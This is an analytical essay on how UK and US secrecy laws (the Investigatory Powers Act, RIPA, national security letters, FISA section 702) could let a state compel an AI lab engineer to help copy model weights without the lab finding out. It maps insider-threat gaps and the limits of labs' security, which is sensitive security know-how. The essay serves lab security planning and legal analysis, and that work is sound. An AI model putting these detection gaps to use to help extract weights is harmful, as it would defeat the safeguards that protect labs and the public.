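# Secrecy duties on staff compelled to help a state, and whether their employer can find out

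## Compelled help, secrecy duties and what an employer might not know

Compelled assistance is help that a state requires by legal order, such as handing over data, changing a system or giving officials access to one. The order often carries a secrecy duty, or gag, which is a legal ban on revealing that the order exists, what it says, or what anyone did under it. Suppose that an engineer at an AI lab can copy the weights of the lab's best model, meaning the files of numbers that hold a trained model. A government orders the engineer to help it obtain a copy and to tell nobody. The lab itself receives no order or notice, so it may never find out.

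The answer depends partly on the difference between the served person and a permitted recipient. The served person is the company or individual to whom officials deliver the order. A permitted recipient is someone the law allows a gagged person to tell, such as a lawyer. A gag can also bind people who were not served. For example, officials may serve a company's legal department and thereby silence a technician who never sees the order. Whether an employer is a permitted recipient is a separate question, and the engineer's case depends almost entirely on it.

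### Why one employee's access matters

Running a stolen model costs far less than training a leading one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power, which at the time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, which is the reason Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives for guarding its weights so closely.

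A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing a copy on its way out. But RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a discovery about how to build better models may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. An engineer compelled to help a state could reveal it in an interview room without touching a computer.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of model weights and warns that one insider could steal years of research in minutes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises the same concern about models that a lab has never released. *AI Security Priorities* lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology as the ways an insider might turn, but it does not include legal orders. Someone with no debts,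 no grievance and a strong respect for the law would be hard to bribe, but that respect makes them more likely to obey a court order.

Anthropic has been unusually open about the limits of its defences. Its risk report of February 2026 excludes two relevant threats from the security standard that protects its most capable models: state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance by compromising an insider, and "sophisticated insiders". The word "sophisticated" is slightly misleading, because the definition is based on access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, and so includes the engineer in the example. The exclusion has widened over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), its public statement of safety commitments, at one stage explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated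 state-compromised insiders", but a revision of May 2025 excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic has controls that make it harder for an engineer acting alone to take the files. The February report lists ten, including a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access to weights, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop a state that had a member of staff helping it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's next report, Anthropic says that no frontier developer meets that standard.

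Outside reviewers reached a similar view. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that both companies are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Security at that level keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. That objection matters for the exact score but hardly for the broad finding, since Anthropic concedes the gap in its own reports.

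Even that scale may overstate how well labs can withstand compulsion, because a home government with a valid order doesn't need to break in. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation that steals weights covertly. RAND does warn that labs will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

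### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The term "insider threat" covers at least four different situations, and an employer's chance of learning the truth differs in each.

In the simplest case, the state orders the company itself to help, so management knows. An interior ministry might order a lab to hand over one customer's chat logs. The lab's chief lawyer would read the order, the chief executive would agree to comply, and an engineer would export the logs. The customer and the public may hear nothing for years. RAND lists this sort of "organizationally approved access" among the ways to reach a company's secrets. Its example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used under court authorisation to monitor internet traffic around the turn of the century.

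A state could also order the company itself to help but allow only a few cleared employees to know about the order. For example, a lab might have two employees with security clearances who handle government requests. An order addressed to the lab would go to them, and they would give an intelligence agency access to a server. Their manager might see them working late but wouldn't be allowed to know why.

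Telephone companies have long worked this way. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report 2015* (2015) describes the arrangement across the 28 countries it covers. In each operating company, a small number of employees, usually with high clearances, deal with the agencies. They may not discuss a demand with their line managers or other colleagues, or reveal that one has arrived. In some countries they may not even disclose that the company has built the technical means to help. The company's directors therefore know little about particular demands, although the company knows that these employees exist and what their job is. The employees themselves do not know much about the demands either, since they process each one "blind", with no information about its purpose.

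In the opening example, the state orders the engineer herself and not her company. Suppose she works abroad and flies home to see her parents. Officers hand her an order that requires her to supply certain files when she is back at work and forbids her to mention it. Her employer has no copy of the order, no cleared employee to ask and no reason to think anything has happened. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 notice from ODNI, the office that heads the American intelligence services, warns that Chinese law "may" force locally employed Chinese nationals of US firms to assist in intelligence work. The notice adds that nobody should rely on it for legal analysis, so it is better evidence of what American counterintelligence officials fear than of what Chinese law requires.

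Finally, someone may press or recruit an employee without a legal order. A self-described recruiter might pay an engineer for harmless "market research" and later ask for a file, or an official might tell an engineer that her brother's business licence would go through faster if she were helpful. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placing of trained candidates in sensitive jobs. It counts threats of legal harm as extortion, and notes that a state can jail people or put pressure on their families. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs are recruiting former intelligence staff to counter espionage. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI has prompted researchers to call for tighter controls on what employees can access.

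An engineer ordered to help a state may be legally bound to secrecy, but one whom a stranger has bribed or threatened is free to tell her employer immediately. If she stays silent, it is because of fear, shame or money. A lab can address those, for example with amnesties or help for relatives, but it cannot promise an employee that she will escape prosecution for breaking a secrecy law.

To the engineer, though, the two can look alike. RAND stresses that an adversary can hide its identity and pose as anybody. A foreign spy could therefore pose as the engineer's own government and give her a forged order that includes a gag. The obvious way to check the order is to show it to the company's lawyers, but the gag forbids that. Being allowed to consult her own lawyer therefore matters for checking whether an order is genuine, as well as for challenging one that is.

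### Four questions to ask of a secrecy law

The United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and China all have laws on compelled help, but these laws differ too much to be summed up as "the government can gag you". Four questions bring out the differences.

1. Whom can the state serve? A law may allow orders only against companies of a certain type, or against any "person". That word does not settle much, because in legal drafting it usually covers companies as well as human beings. It also matters whether the state can reach the individual in practice, through residence, nationality, travel or family.
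2. Who must stay silent? The duty may bind the served person alone, or also every employee, contractor and adviser who learns of the order.
3. Whom may they tell? A law may name lawyers, oversight bodies, or people whose help is necessary to carry out the order. An employer might qualify under such a heading without appearing by name.
4. How does the silence end, and what is the punishment for breaking it? A gag may lapse on a date, end with official permission, fall to a court challenge or last indefinitely. Vodafone reports that in many countries a breach is a serious criminal offence that could lead to prison or cost the company its operating licence.

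Some of these statutes may not cover an AI lab, because lawmakers wrote most of them for telephone and internet companies. Even in 2015, Vodafone complained that in many countries the basic framework for official access to communications dated from before the consumer internet, and that some of the powers were in the terms of operators' licences. An AI lab normally has no such licence, but it does run an online service and store what users type, and it may rent its computers from a cloud company that the older laws plainly cover. Whether that makes the lab a "provider" depends on each statute's wording, so the question has to be answered country by country. A law that doesn't cover the lab might still cover the people who work there.

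### The argument that an employer can never find out

The pessimistic view is that if a state secretly compels an engineer at the lab in the opening example to help it, the lab will not find out, whatever it does. The argument for this view has six premises.

1. The state can order an employee without ordering the company.
2. The order forbids the employee to tell the employer.
3. The employee obeys, both in giving the help and in keeping quiet about it.
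4. No lawful statement or silence, by the employee or anyone else, gives the order away.
5. The act itself leaves nothing that the employer could recognise as compelled.
6. No court will reveal the order.

Therefore the employer can never find out.

Each premise rules out one way the company might find out. The first rules out notice to the company. The second and third together rule out a confession, and both are needed because an employee can disclose even when the law forbids it. The fourth deals with indirect signals, such as a routine assurance that stops appearing. The fifth concerns physical and digital traces, and the sixth concerns judges. The argument leaves out leaks by officials and accidents, so "never" is already a little too strong. Its defenders can reply that a company cannot rely on such luck when it plans.

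A company knows things only through people, so "find out" here means that somebody with authority over the lab's security learns that a state has compelled a member of staff. Suspecting it is not enough. The phrase "recognise as compelled", in the fifth premise, matters because a lab might catch an engineer copying files and still be unable to tell whether she was bribed, careless or under orders. Discovering the copying may be enough to stop the loss, but the lab would need to know why she did it to decide whether to dismiss her, defend her or go to court.

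Because the conclusion is universal, one false premise in one country defeats it there, but managers in that country may still not find out. Vodafone describes an arrangement in which the state orders the company to help but only cleared staff may know. The first premise is false in that case, since the company has received an order, yet the managers still don't know about it. A premise can also fail too late to help, if a gag lifts years after the weights have gone.

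## United Kingdom: silence owed by the company and by each employee

British law treats the company and the employee differently. The main statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, governs interception, state hacking and the records that communications companies keep. Under it, ministers give long-lasting notices to companies, while police and intelligence agencies carry out warrants and can call on almost anybody for help. An older law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets officials demand the keys to encrypted data. Under the 2016 Act, a warrant can oblige the engineer from the opening example to keep quiet but probably can't oblige her to help.

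### Notices go to the company

A national security notice, under section 252, requires a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps that a Secretary of State (a senior minister) considers necessary for national security. A technical capability notice, under section 253, requires an operator to build or keep the ability to help with later warrants. For example, a messaging company might have to remain able to remove encryption it applied itself. A Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges who oversee surveillance powers, must approve the minister's decision before either notice is given.

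Under the government's guidance, *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025), a national security notice can require an operator to do anything that facilitates the work of an intelligence service, as long as the main purpose isn't something that needs a warrant. The code's examples are modest, such as sending a communication by a safer route. But a notice can also require "services or facilities" that make an intelligence service more effective, which could arguably include a private copy of a lab's best model for the agency's analysts.

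The company would at least know about the notice. Section 255 requires the minister to consult the recipient before giving either kind of notice, and in practice officials start talking to the company long beforehand. During the consultation, the two sides agree on who in the company will receive the notice, or, if they can't agree, officials pick a senior executive. The first premise of the pessimistic argument is therefore false for notices, because the state cannot order the employee without ordering the company.

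Section 255(8) forbids the company, and anyone employed or engaged in its business, from disclosing the notice's existence or contents "to any other person" without the minister's permission. It lists no exceptions, so, read literally, an employee who handles the notice needs that permission to tell a lawyer, a colleague or the chief executive. The ban seems to begin only when the minister gives the notice, so it would not cover the consultation stage, though officials may well ask for confidentiality then too.

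The notices code lists disclosures that a minister might permit. An operator might be allowed to tell people who are working with it to carry out the notice, another operator whose systems the notice affects or, exceptionally, a regulator. It might also be allowed to tell a legal adviser, but only for legal proceedings that are under way or in prospect. Someone who wants a lawyer to check whether the notice is valid would have to rely on the last item, which covers anything the minister approves in advance. Only the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office, which supervises the system, may be told of a notice without the minister's agreement.

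Managers and directors aren't on the list, so a cautious lawyer would tell an employee to ask permission before briefing them. She could argue that she doesn't need it, because the company is a legal person and already has the notice. But each director is a separate person, and the code calls for permission even to tell people who help carry out the notice.

The code also makes it likely that few people inside the company will know. A technical capability notice may require government vetting for staff who work with interception or hacking capabilities, and the company must divide their roles so that each person has only the information the job requires. A national security notice might require the operator to keep "a pool of trusted staff" for sensitive services. This resembles the arrangement Vodafone described. Managers still have some role, because they must report concerns about a vetted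 employee to the Home Office, the interior ministry, and a notice may require a procedure for raising incidents with senior management.

### What changed in 2024

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 amended section 255 so that these notices lapse after two years unless the minister renews them or adds new requirements. Renewal must happen in the last 30 days of that period, and it requires consultation with the company and a Judicial Commissioner's approval. A company therefore can't lose track of an old notice after the executive who signed for it leaves. But nothing in section 255 releases anyone from the duty of secrecy when a notice lapses.

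The amended section also lets the minister enforce the secrecy duty in the civil courts. Previously the enforcement clause mentioned only the duty to comply. The usual remedy would be an injunction, a court order to stop, and someone who defies one can go to prison for contempt of court. A first breach of section 255(8) is not itself a crime under that section, so the secrecy duty for notices carries a milder penalty than the one for warrants, although it is stricter about lawyers.

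Another addition is the notification notice, which obliges an operator to tell the minister before it makes certain changes to its service. One of the code's examples is a company that cuts the time it keeps data from six months to seven days. For a chatbot company, that could mean warning the government before it starts deleting chats sooner. The notice doesn't let the minister block the change, and it can go only to an operator that has already helped with a warrant, authorisation or notice. It carries the same secrecy duty as the other notices.

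A company that objects to a national security or technical capability notice can ask for a review, which normally takes up to 180 days. During the review, it does not have to make the disputed changes, but it must not weaken its existing ability to assist. It can also bring a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court for surveillance complaints, as Apple did against the Home Secretary.

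### Warrants can reach one person

The state can more easily reach an individual through a warrant for "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking and other ways of obtaining data from devices. Section 126 lets the agency that holds the warrant act together with other people and serve a copy on "any person" it thinks may be able to help. The section does not distinguish between companies and individuals, or between directors and junior employees. Section 41 gives a similar power for interception warrants.

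The agency must bring the warrant's contents to the person's attention, but under the *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* (2025) it may hand over the warrant without its schedules, or some schedules without the rest of the warrant. An engineer might therefore receive a description of a set of files without learning why the agency wants them, which also makes it harder for her to tell a real warrant from a forged one.

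Section 128 places an enforceable duty to assist on telecommunications operators alone, although section 126 refers more broadly to "requiring" a person to provide assistance. An operator must take the steps that the agency notifies to it, unless they are not reasonably practicable, and the minister can go to court if it refuses. When a police force or similar body holds the warrant, a minister must approve those steps beforehand. These rules do not apply to a served person who is not an operator. Sections 126 to 128 set no penalty for her if she refuses, and they give nobody a right to sue her.

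The engineer must therefore keep the warrant secret, but the agency can only ask her to copy the files. She may not realise that she can refuse, because two officers with a document approved by a minister are unlikely to begin by telling her so, and she may not think to ask.

A company's system administrator is probably not an operator herself. The Act defines an operator as a "person" who provides a telecommunications service or controls a telecommunication system, and she may well hold the administrator's password. But the secrecy provisions list operators and the people who work for them separately, which would have little point if every system administrator were an operator. The company controls the system, and she looks after it on the company's behalf.

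The agency could also serve the company, which could then instruct her to help. Refusing would put her job at risk, but the company would already know about the demand.

She might also agree to help. The equipment interference code allows agencies to work with willing people without serving anything on them. Section 99 of the Act treats conduct in accordance with a warrant as lawful for all purposes, so an engineer who copied files for the agency within the warrant's terms would commit no computer crime. This removes one of the main deterrents to insiders. The third premise of the pessimistic argument, that the employee obeys, therefore depends in this case more on persuasion than on law.

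### Could a warrant cover model weights?

The wording of section 99 readily covers a lab's model weights. A warrant under that section authorises interference with any equipment to obtain communications, equipment data or "any other information". The equipment interference code counts desktop computers, hard disks and USB sticks as equipment, so a lab's servers clearly qualify too. Weights are information stored on those servers, and they may also be a communication, because section 135 defines that word to include "data of any description". An interception warrant fits less well because it is meant for messages in transit or stored in a telecommunication system.

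The larger obstacle is justifying the warrant. An intelligence agency needs a minister to decide that the warrant is necessary, for instance for national security or against serious crime, and that the intrusion is proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews the decision. Taking a company's weights to help a domestic competitor would be harder to justify than taking them because the agency suspected that the model could help design weapons and that the lab was hiding this. The list in section 99 has no exception for trade secrets, so the outcome would depend on the facts.

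A warrant under section 99 authorises interference with equipment, and a person answering questions is not interfering with equipment. On that wording, officers could use the warrant to seek a file that records an engineer's discovery about how to build better models, but not to make her explain the discovery.

### Who may not speak, and about what

For equipment interference warrants, section 132 binds officials, the police, telecommunications operators, and anyone employed or engaged for any business of an operator. It also binds anyone to whom somebody has disclosed a protected fact. An officer can therefore silence the engineer without serving her with anything, merely by telling her that a warrant exists. If she tells her manager, the manager comes under the same duty.

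The protected facts include the warrant's existence and contents, any requirement to help, and the steps anyone took to carry it out. The engineer can't safely tell her employer that an agency asked for her help and that she refused, because the request is itself secret. Section 57 sets nearly the same rule for interception warrants, except that it protects all material obtained under the warrant, whereas section 132 protects such material only in a form that identifies where it came from.

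Section 133 lists the disclosures that a person bound by section 132 may make, under four heads. Section 58 lists the equivalent disclosures for interception.

- Disclosures that the warrant authorises, that its addressee authorises (normally the agency carrying it out), or that the terms of the request for help authorise.
- Disclosures to oversight bodies, including Judicial Commissioners, the police complaints office and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. A Judicial Commissioner can also authorise disclosure to somebody else.
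- Disclosures for legal proceedings, and between a lawyer and a client when the lawyer is advising on this part of the Act.
- Official statistics, and information about warrants in general rather than any particular one. A warrant canary would test the edge of that exception.

No head names the employer, but the engineer can ask either the agency or a Judicial Commissioner for permission to tell her head of security. The agency would presumably refuse if it wanted to keep the lab from finding out. A Commissioner is independent of the agency but has no duty to agree.

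An engineer may also be able to inform the lab through its own lawyers. The legal-advice exception covers disclosures by a client "or by a representative of L's client", where L is the lawyer. If the lab is the client, an engineer who asks its in-house counsel what the Act requires of the lab might qualify as the lab's representative, and counsel could then advise the lab. This would be a bold reading, since it would allow disclosure to an employer through its lawyers when Parliament left out an exception for employers. Consulting her own solicitor would be much safer. But the reading is not absurd, and its chances of success matter because of how Parliament wrote the offence.

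### Five years in prison, with or without knowledge

Breaking either duty can bring up to five years in prison. For equipment interference, section 134 makes disclosure an offence only if the person "knew that the disclosure was in breach". An engineer who honestly believed that she could speak to the company's counsel would appear to lack that knowledge. But a jury would have to believe her, which would be difficult if an officer had warned her in writing.

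For interception, section 59 as Parliament passed it makes it an offence to fail to comply with section 57, with no mention of knowledge. Its narrow defence covers someone who could not reasonably have been expected to prevent the disclosure after becoming aware of the matter. English courts often presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, so they might read a knowledge requirement into the offence.

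The difference affects colleagues who discover something by accident. Suppose a security analyst notices the engineer copying weights at two in the morning and reports it to his manager. If the engineer was acting under an equipment interference warrant, the analyst has disclosed a step taken to carry it out. He commits no offence under section 134, because he did not know there was a warrant. The wording of section 59 would protect him less clearly if he had instead reported an odd device that was copying network traffic under an interception warrant. For the theft of weights, which is the more worrying case, a lab can continue its ordinary monitoring without putting staff who are unaware of a warrant at risk of prosecution.

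### Orders to surrender keys

Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 is narrower but has more force against an individual. Section 49 applies where officials have lawfully obtained encrypted information, or are likely to, and believe that somebody has the key, which can be a password. They can give that person a notice to hand over the information in readable form or, in some cases, the key itself. An engineer who has the password to a seized drive full of model weights can therefore be compelled personally. Knowingly failing to comply is a crime, with up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

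This older Act also protects junior staff in a way that sections 126 to 128 of the 2016 Act do not. If an employee has the key because of her job, and the company or a colleague also has it, officials must normally give the notice to a senior officer, such as a director, manager or company secretary. They may give it to her only if they cannot reasonably reach a senior officer or a more senior employee, so in most cases someone fairly high up learns of the demand.

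Section 49 has an exception for "special circumstances" in which going to the senior person would defeat the notice's purpose. The obvious case is an investigation into the directors themselves. Officials could also invoke the exception if they thought management would wipe the drive or warn a suspect. Because the exception depends on the purpose of the particular notice, a general preference for dealing quietly with junior staff should not be enough.

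Under this Act, a notice is secret only if it contains a secrecy requirement. Officials may include one only if it is reasonable to keep the way they obtained the information secret from a particular person, for example to protect an investigation. The requirement binds the recipient and everyone else who becomes aware of the notice. Section 54 makes it an offence, known as tipping off, to reveal the notice, its contents or what anyone did because of it, and the maximum sentence is again five years. There are defences for seeking legal advice, for disclosures authorised by the notice or the person who gave it, and for people who neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the notice was secret.

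A person bound to secrecy has a defence if software designed to detect that a key is no longer secure raised the alarm by itself, and they could not reasonably have been expected to stop it. A lab whose key-management system automatically alerts the security team when someone exports a key may therefore learn that the key is compromised without anybody breaking the law. The alert would not reveal that a state was responsible.

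### Is an AI lab a telecommunications operator?

A lab is probably an operator. If it were not, it could not receive a notice (unless it was proposing to become one), and section 128 could not oblige it to help with a warrant. Section 261 of the 2016 Act defines a telecommunications service as access to, or facilities for using, a telecommunication system, including services that help people to create, manage or store communications. According to the notices code, the definitions are "intentionally broad" and cover web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services. A public chatbot probably fits them too, because it takes in text over the internet, sends text back and stores the conversation.

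The code even treats a car-hire company as providing a telecommunications service when customers book through an online form. By that reasoning, a chatbot with an account page surely qualifies too. But under the code, the provider of a website or app is an operator "only insofar as" it provides such a service, so a lab could argue that its training cluster has nothing to do with its chatbot and lies outside the regime.

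This argument has two weaknesses. First, the Act also covers anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the UK, which it defines as anything that exists to help transmit communications electrically. Taken literally, that includes the lab's internal network and nearly every other UK business's, though a court might hesitate to go so far. Second, the secrecy duty is wider than the limit suggests, because section 132 binds people who work for "any business" of an operator. If the chatbot makes the lab an operator, a researcher who never works on the chatbot must still keep a warrant secret.

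The code rules out technical capability notices for interception or hacking where a service has, or plans to have, fewer than 10,000 users. This helps small labs, but they may still have to carry out warrants.

Even if a lab fell outside the definition, it would still be exposed through its cloud provider, which is clearly an operator. An agency could serve a warrant on the provider for data on the lab's rented machines. The provider's staff would then have to keep the warrant secret from the lab, and the lab would have no employee of its own to ask about it.

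### An engineer in a London lab

Suppose the engineer works in London for the British subsidiary of an American AI company, and two officers visit her at home with a copy of an equipment interference warrant. The four questions then have these answers.

1. Whom can the state serve? It can serve her, without serving the subsidiary. It can also serve the subsidiary, or serve the American parent through an office in the UK. Only the two companies can come under an enforceable duty to help with the warrant, and section 128 allows enforcement only against a person in the UK, which leaves the parent largely out of reach.
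2. Who must stay silent? She must, whether or not she helps. If officials serve the subsidiary instead, everyone there who learns of the warrant must stay silent too. The parent is a separate company in law, so nobody in London may tell it without authority. If the people who control the security of the weights sit in California, her direct employer could know about the warrant while those people do not.
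3. Whom may she tell? She can tell her own lawyer, in order to get advice on the Act, and a Judicial Commissioner. She may tell her manager only if the agency or a Commissioner agrees.
4. How does the silence end, and what is the punishment for breaking it? Section 132 gives no end date. The exceptions refer to the person to whom the warrant "is or was addressed", which suggests that the duty outlasts the warrant. Changing jobs doesn't release her either, because the duty attaches to anyone who has been told. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

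In Britain, the state can approach an employee without telling her company, and by default she may not report it. These are the first two premises of the pessimistic argument, although the first holds only weakly because the warrant gives the agency no way to force her to copy the files. The lab's best protection may be to teach its staff about this before an officer approaches any of them. General information about the Act is not secret, so a lab can lawfully tell every engineer that she may see a solicitor and go to a Judicial Commissioner, and that section 128 puts the duty to help on the operator, not on her.

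## United States: gags that name the people who may be told

In American law, whether a compelled employee may tell her employer depends on the power used to compel her, because each has its own secrecy clause. The grand jury's clause doesn't bind witnesses. A national security letter comes with a list of people the recipient may tell, which often includes colleagues. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is stricter for an engineer, because it lets the government direct an individual to help and gives her no such list.

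### What a national security letter can demand

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without a judge's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* lists five statutes that authorise such letters. Four concern financial and credit records. The fifth, section 2709 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2018), covers a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and is the one that could apply to an AI lab.

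The FBI's director can issue a letter, as can officials the director designates, down to the special agent in charge of a field office. Whoever issues it must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation to protect against international terrorism or foreign spying. The letter must also identify a particular person, entity, telephone number or account. It can demand the customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls. Section 2709 also mentions a wider category, "electronic communication transactional records", when it sets out the provider's duty, but not when it lists what the FBI may request. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that the shorter list governs.

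The FBI might therefore use a national security letter to ask a chatbot company who opened the account behind a certain email address, and when. It can't use one to ask for the conversations or for model weights, which aren't records about a customer. Section 2709 doesn't require anyone to do technical work beyond retrieving records the provider already has, so the FBI can't use a letter to make an engineer open a server, install software or explain a discovery. If two people show her a national security letter and tell her to copy the weights, they have misread the law or forged the letter.

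A lab could dispute that section 2709 covers its chatbot. The section names only communication services, while other surveillance statutes also cover a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot looks more like a remote computing service, since the user exchanges text with a computer rather than another person. That argument is weaker if the product lets users share chats or message each other.

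### The gag, clause by clause

Section 2709(c) imposes a gag only if the FBI issues a certificate and notifies the recipient of the right to court review. In the certificate, an official of the same rank as those who can issue letters must state that disclosure may endanger national security or somebody's life or safety, or may interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. "May" is a low standard, and the FBI itself certifies that it is met.

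The ban covers the provider and any "officer, employee, or agent" of it. They may not tell anyone that the FBI has sought or obtained records under the section. There are three exceptions:

- people who need to know in order to comply with the request;
- an attorney, to obtain legal advice or assistance about it;
- anyone else whom the FBI's director, or the director's designee, permits.

Anyone who uses an exception to tell someone else must warn the listener about the gag, which then binds the listener too. The statute applies the gag to the listener "in the same manner" as to the original recipient, so the same exceptions should apply. For instance, a database administrator whom the engineer asks for help may consult his own lawyer.

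The FBI can ask which helpers and specially approved people have been told or are about to be, but it cannot ask this about lawyers. Nobody needs permission before asking a colleague for necessary help, but an engineer who knows that the FBI may ask for names will probably tell few people.

These exceptions are fairly recent. According to the history printed with section 2709 of the U.S. Code, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, the text before 2006 banned disclosure to "any person", with no stated exceptions. Congress made the right to consult a lawyer explicit that year, after two courts had found the absolute ban constitutionally suspect. It rewrote the clause in its present form in 2015.

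### A letter to the company, and one with her name on it

Suppose the FBI sends a letter to the lab's legal department, which asks an engineer to look up an account. She may tell the colleague who controls the database and the manager who has to approve her query, because she can't comply without them, but she may not tell colleagues whose help she doesn't need. The letter is served on the lab, so at least its lawyers know about it before she does.

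Suppose the FBI addresses the letter to a lab employee by name and hands it to her at home. Section 2709(a) places the duty on the "provider" and covers records in the provider's "custody or possession", so the sensible reading is that she has received the letter on the lab's behalf. She could argue that telling the people who run the lab is not disclosure, or that the lab has to know because it has to comply. But if she can retrieve the records alone, an FBI agent might reply that nobody else's help is necessary.

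The second exception allows her to consult "an attorney" without requiring that the attorney be her own, so she doesn't need to win that argument. The lab's general counsel is an attorney, and the request concerns the lab's records. Telling the employer's lawyers is therefore close to the plain meaning of the US wording, though in Britain it would require a bold reading of the law. The general counsel would come under the same gag and might not be free to brief the head of security, but the lab would have somebody who knows about the letter and can decide whether to contest it.

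The first premise of the pessimistic argument is false for national security letters, and the second is nearly false. This should reassure a lab only a little, because these letters can't be used to obtain its weights anyway.

### Penalties, old gags and how many letters there are

Under 18 U.S.C. 1510(e), a person who breaks the gag can be imprisoned for up to five years, but only if they have been notified of it and break it knowingly and "with the intent to obstruct" an investigation or court proceeding. An engineer who tells her manager because she is frightened and wants advice has probably not committed this crime. The British offences carry the same maximum sentence but do not require intent to obstruct.

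The FBI must also review old gags. Under termination procedures it adopted in November 2015 on Congress's instructions, agents reconsider a gag three years after a full investigation opens and again when the investigation closes. If the facts no longer justify secrecy, the FBI lifts the gag and notifies the recipient. If the FBI sends a letter in the fourth year of an investigation, however, it need not review the gag until the investigation closes, and if it keeps a gag after the closing review, it never has to review that gag again. The recipient can also ask for court review under 18 U.S.C. 3511.

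ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year for 2023 to 2025. One letter can contain several requests, and these letters contained between 29,203 and 37,267 requests a year. The Congressional Research Service reports 47,000 requests in 2005, so the FBI uses the power less than it did then. The recent totals include letters to banks and credit agencies and don't show whether any went to an AI lab.

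### Section 702: an employee can count as a provider

Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send written directives to electronic communication service providers. A directive requires the provider to immediately give all the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, in a way that protects its secrecy.

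Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, these providers include telephone companies, communication services and remote computing services, so a lab with a public chatbot almost certainly qualifies. The definition also covers "an officer, employee, custodian, or agent" of any other listed provider. Read literally, the definition makes an engineer at the lab a provider herself, so the government could send a directive to her and nothing to the lab.

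The wording may have a more innocent explanation. A company acts through people, so officials need to be able to hand a directive to an officer and hold that officer to it. FISA also uses a nearly identical definition in the part that shields those who assist the government from lawsuits, where including employees clearly benefits them. But neither point removes the literal meaning. Because directives are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the government has ever bypassed a company to serve a directive on an employee.

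The definition included employees long before its latest amendment. Congress's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) added the word "custodian" and a new category of company: any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. The new category could include the owner of a data centre where a lab rents space, or a contractor that maintains the lab's servers, and "custodian" might then cover the person who holds the keys to the server room.

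Congress apparently intended a much narrower change. The surveillance court had ruled that a certain kind of technology company fell outside the old definition, and the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted to include it. In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the committee said that the change was exclusively for that kind of company and that the number involved was "extremely small". Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, correctly objected that the enacted wording reaches a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The Record reported in 2024 that the committee had unanimously approved a bill to narrow the definition, but the broad version was still in the U.S. Code in June 2026.

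The definition of a provider, however broad, doesn't expand what officials may collect. According to the committee's statement, the government may not use section 702 to target any entity inside the United States, including a business. A directive could require an engineer in California to give officials access to a foreign user's chats, but it could not lawfully require her to hand over her employer's weights. A foreign lab that rents American cloud servers has less protection, because it could be a target itself. The government would still have to show that the lab's weights fall within what the court has allowed it to collect.

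The secrecy rule is also vaguer than the one for national security letters. A directive requires the provider to help in a way that keeps the collection secret, but the statute doesn't list who may be told. An engineer who received one could argue that telling the lab's general counsel doesn't endanger secrecy. But the directive is classified, and a separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 798, makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to wilfully give classified information about communications intelligence to an unauthorised person. Her right to challenge the directive in the surveillance court implies that she can have a lawyer, who may need a security clearance first, but the directive statute doesn't mention her employer.

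### Repealed, but still running

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that little changed that day because a transitional rule keeps every existing order, authorisation and directive in force until its own expiry date. Lawmakers have said the surveillance court gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a Brennan Center calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

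Until then, a provider with an existing directive must obey it. The government can ask the surveillance court to order compliance, and the court can hold the provider in contempt if it disobeys. It is less clear whether an engineer who receives her first directive in December 2026 must obey it. She could argue that the transitional rule preserves old directives but doesn't allow new ones. The government would answer that officials may keep issuing directives under the March authorisation because it is still in effect. The government's argument is probably stronger, since the repealed provisions continue to apply to authorisations that are still in effect.

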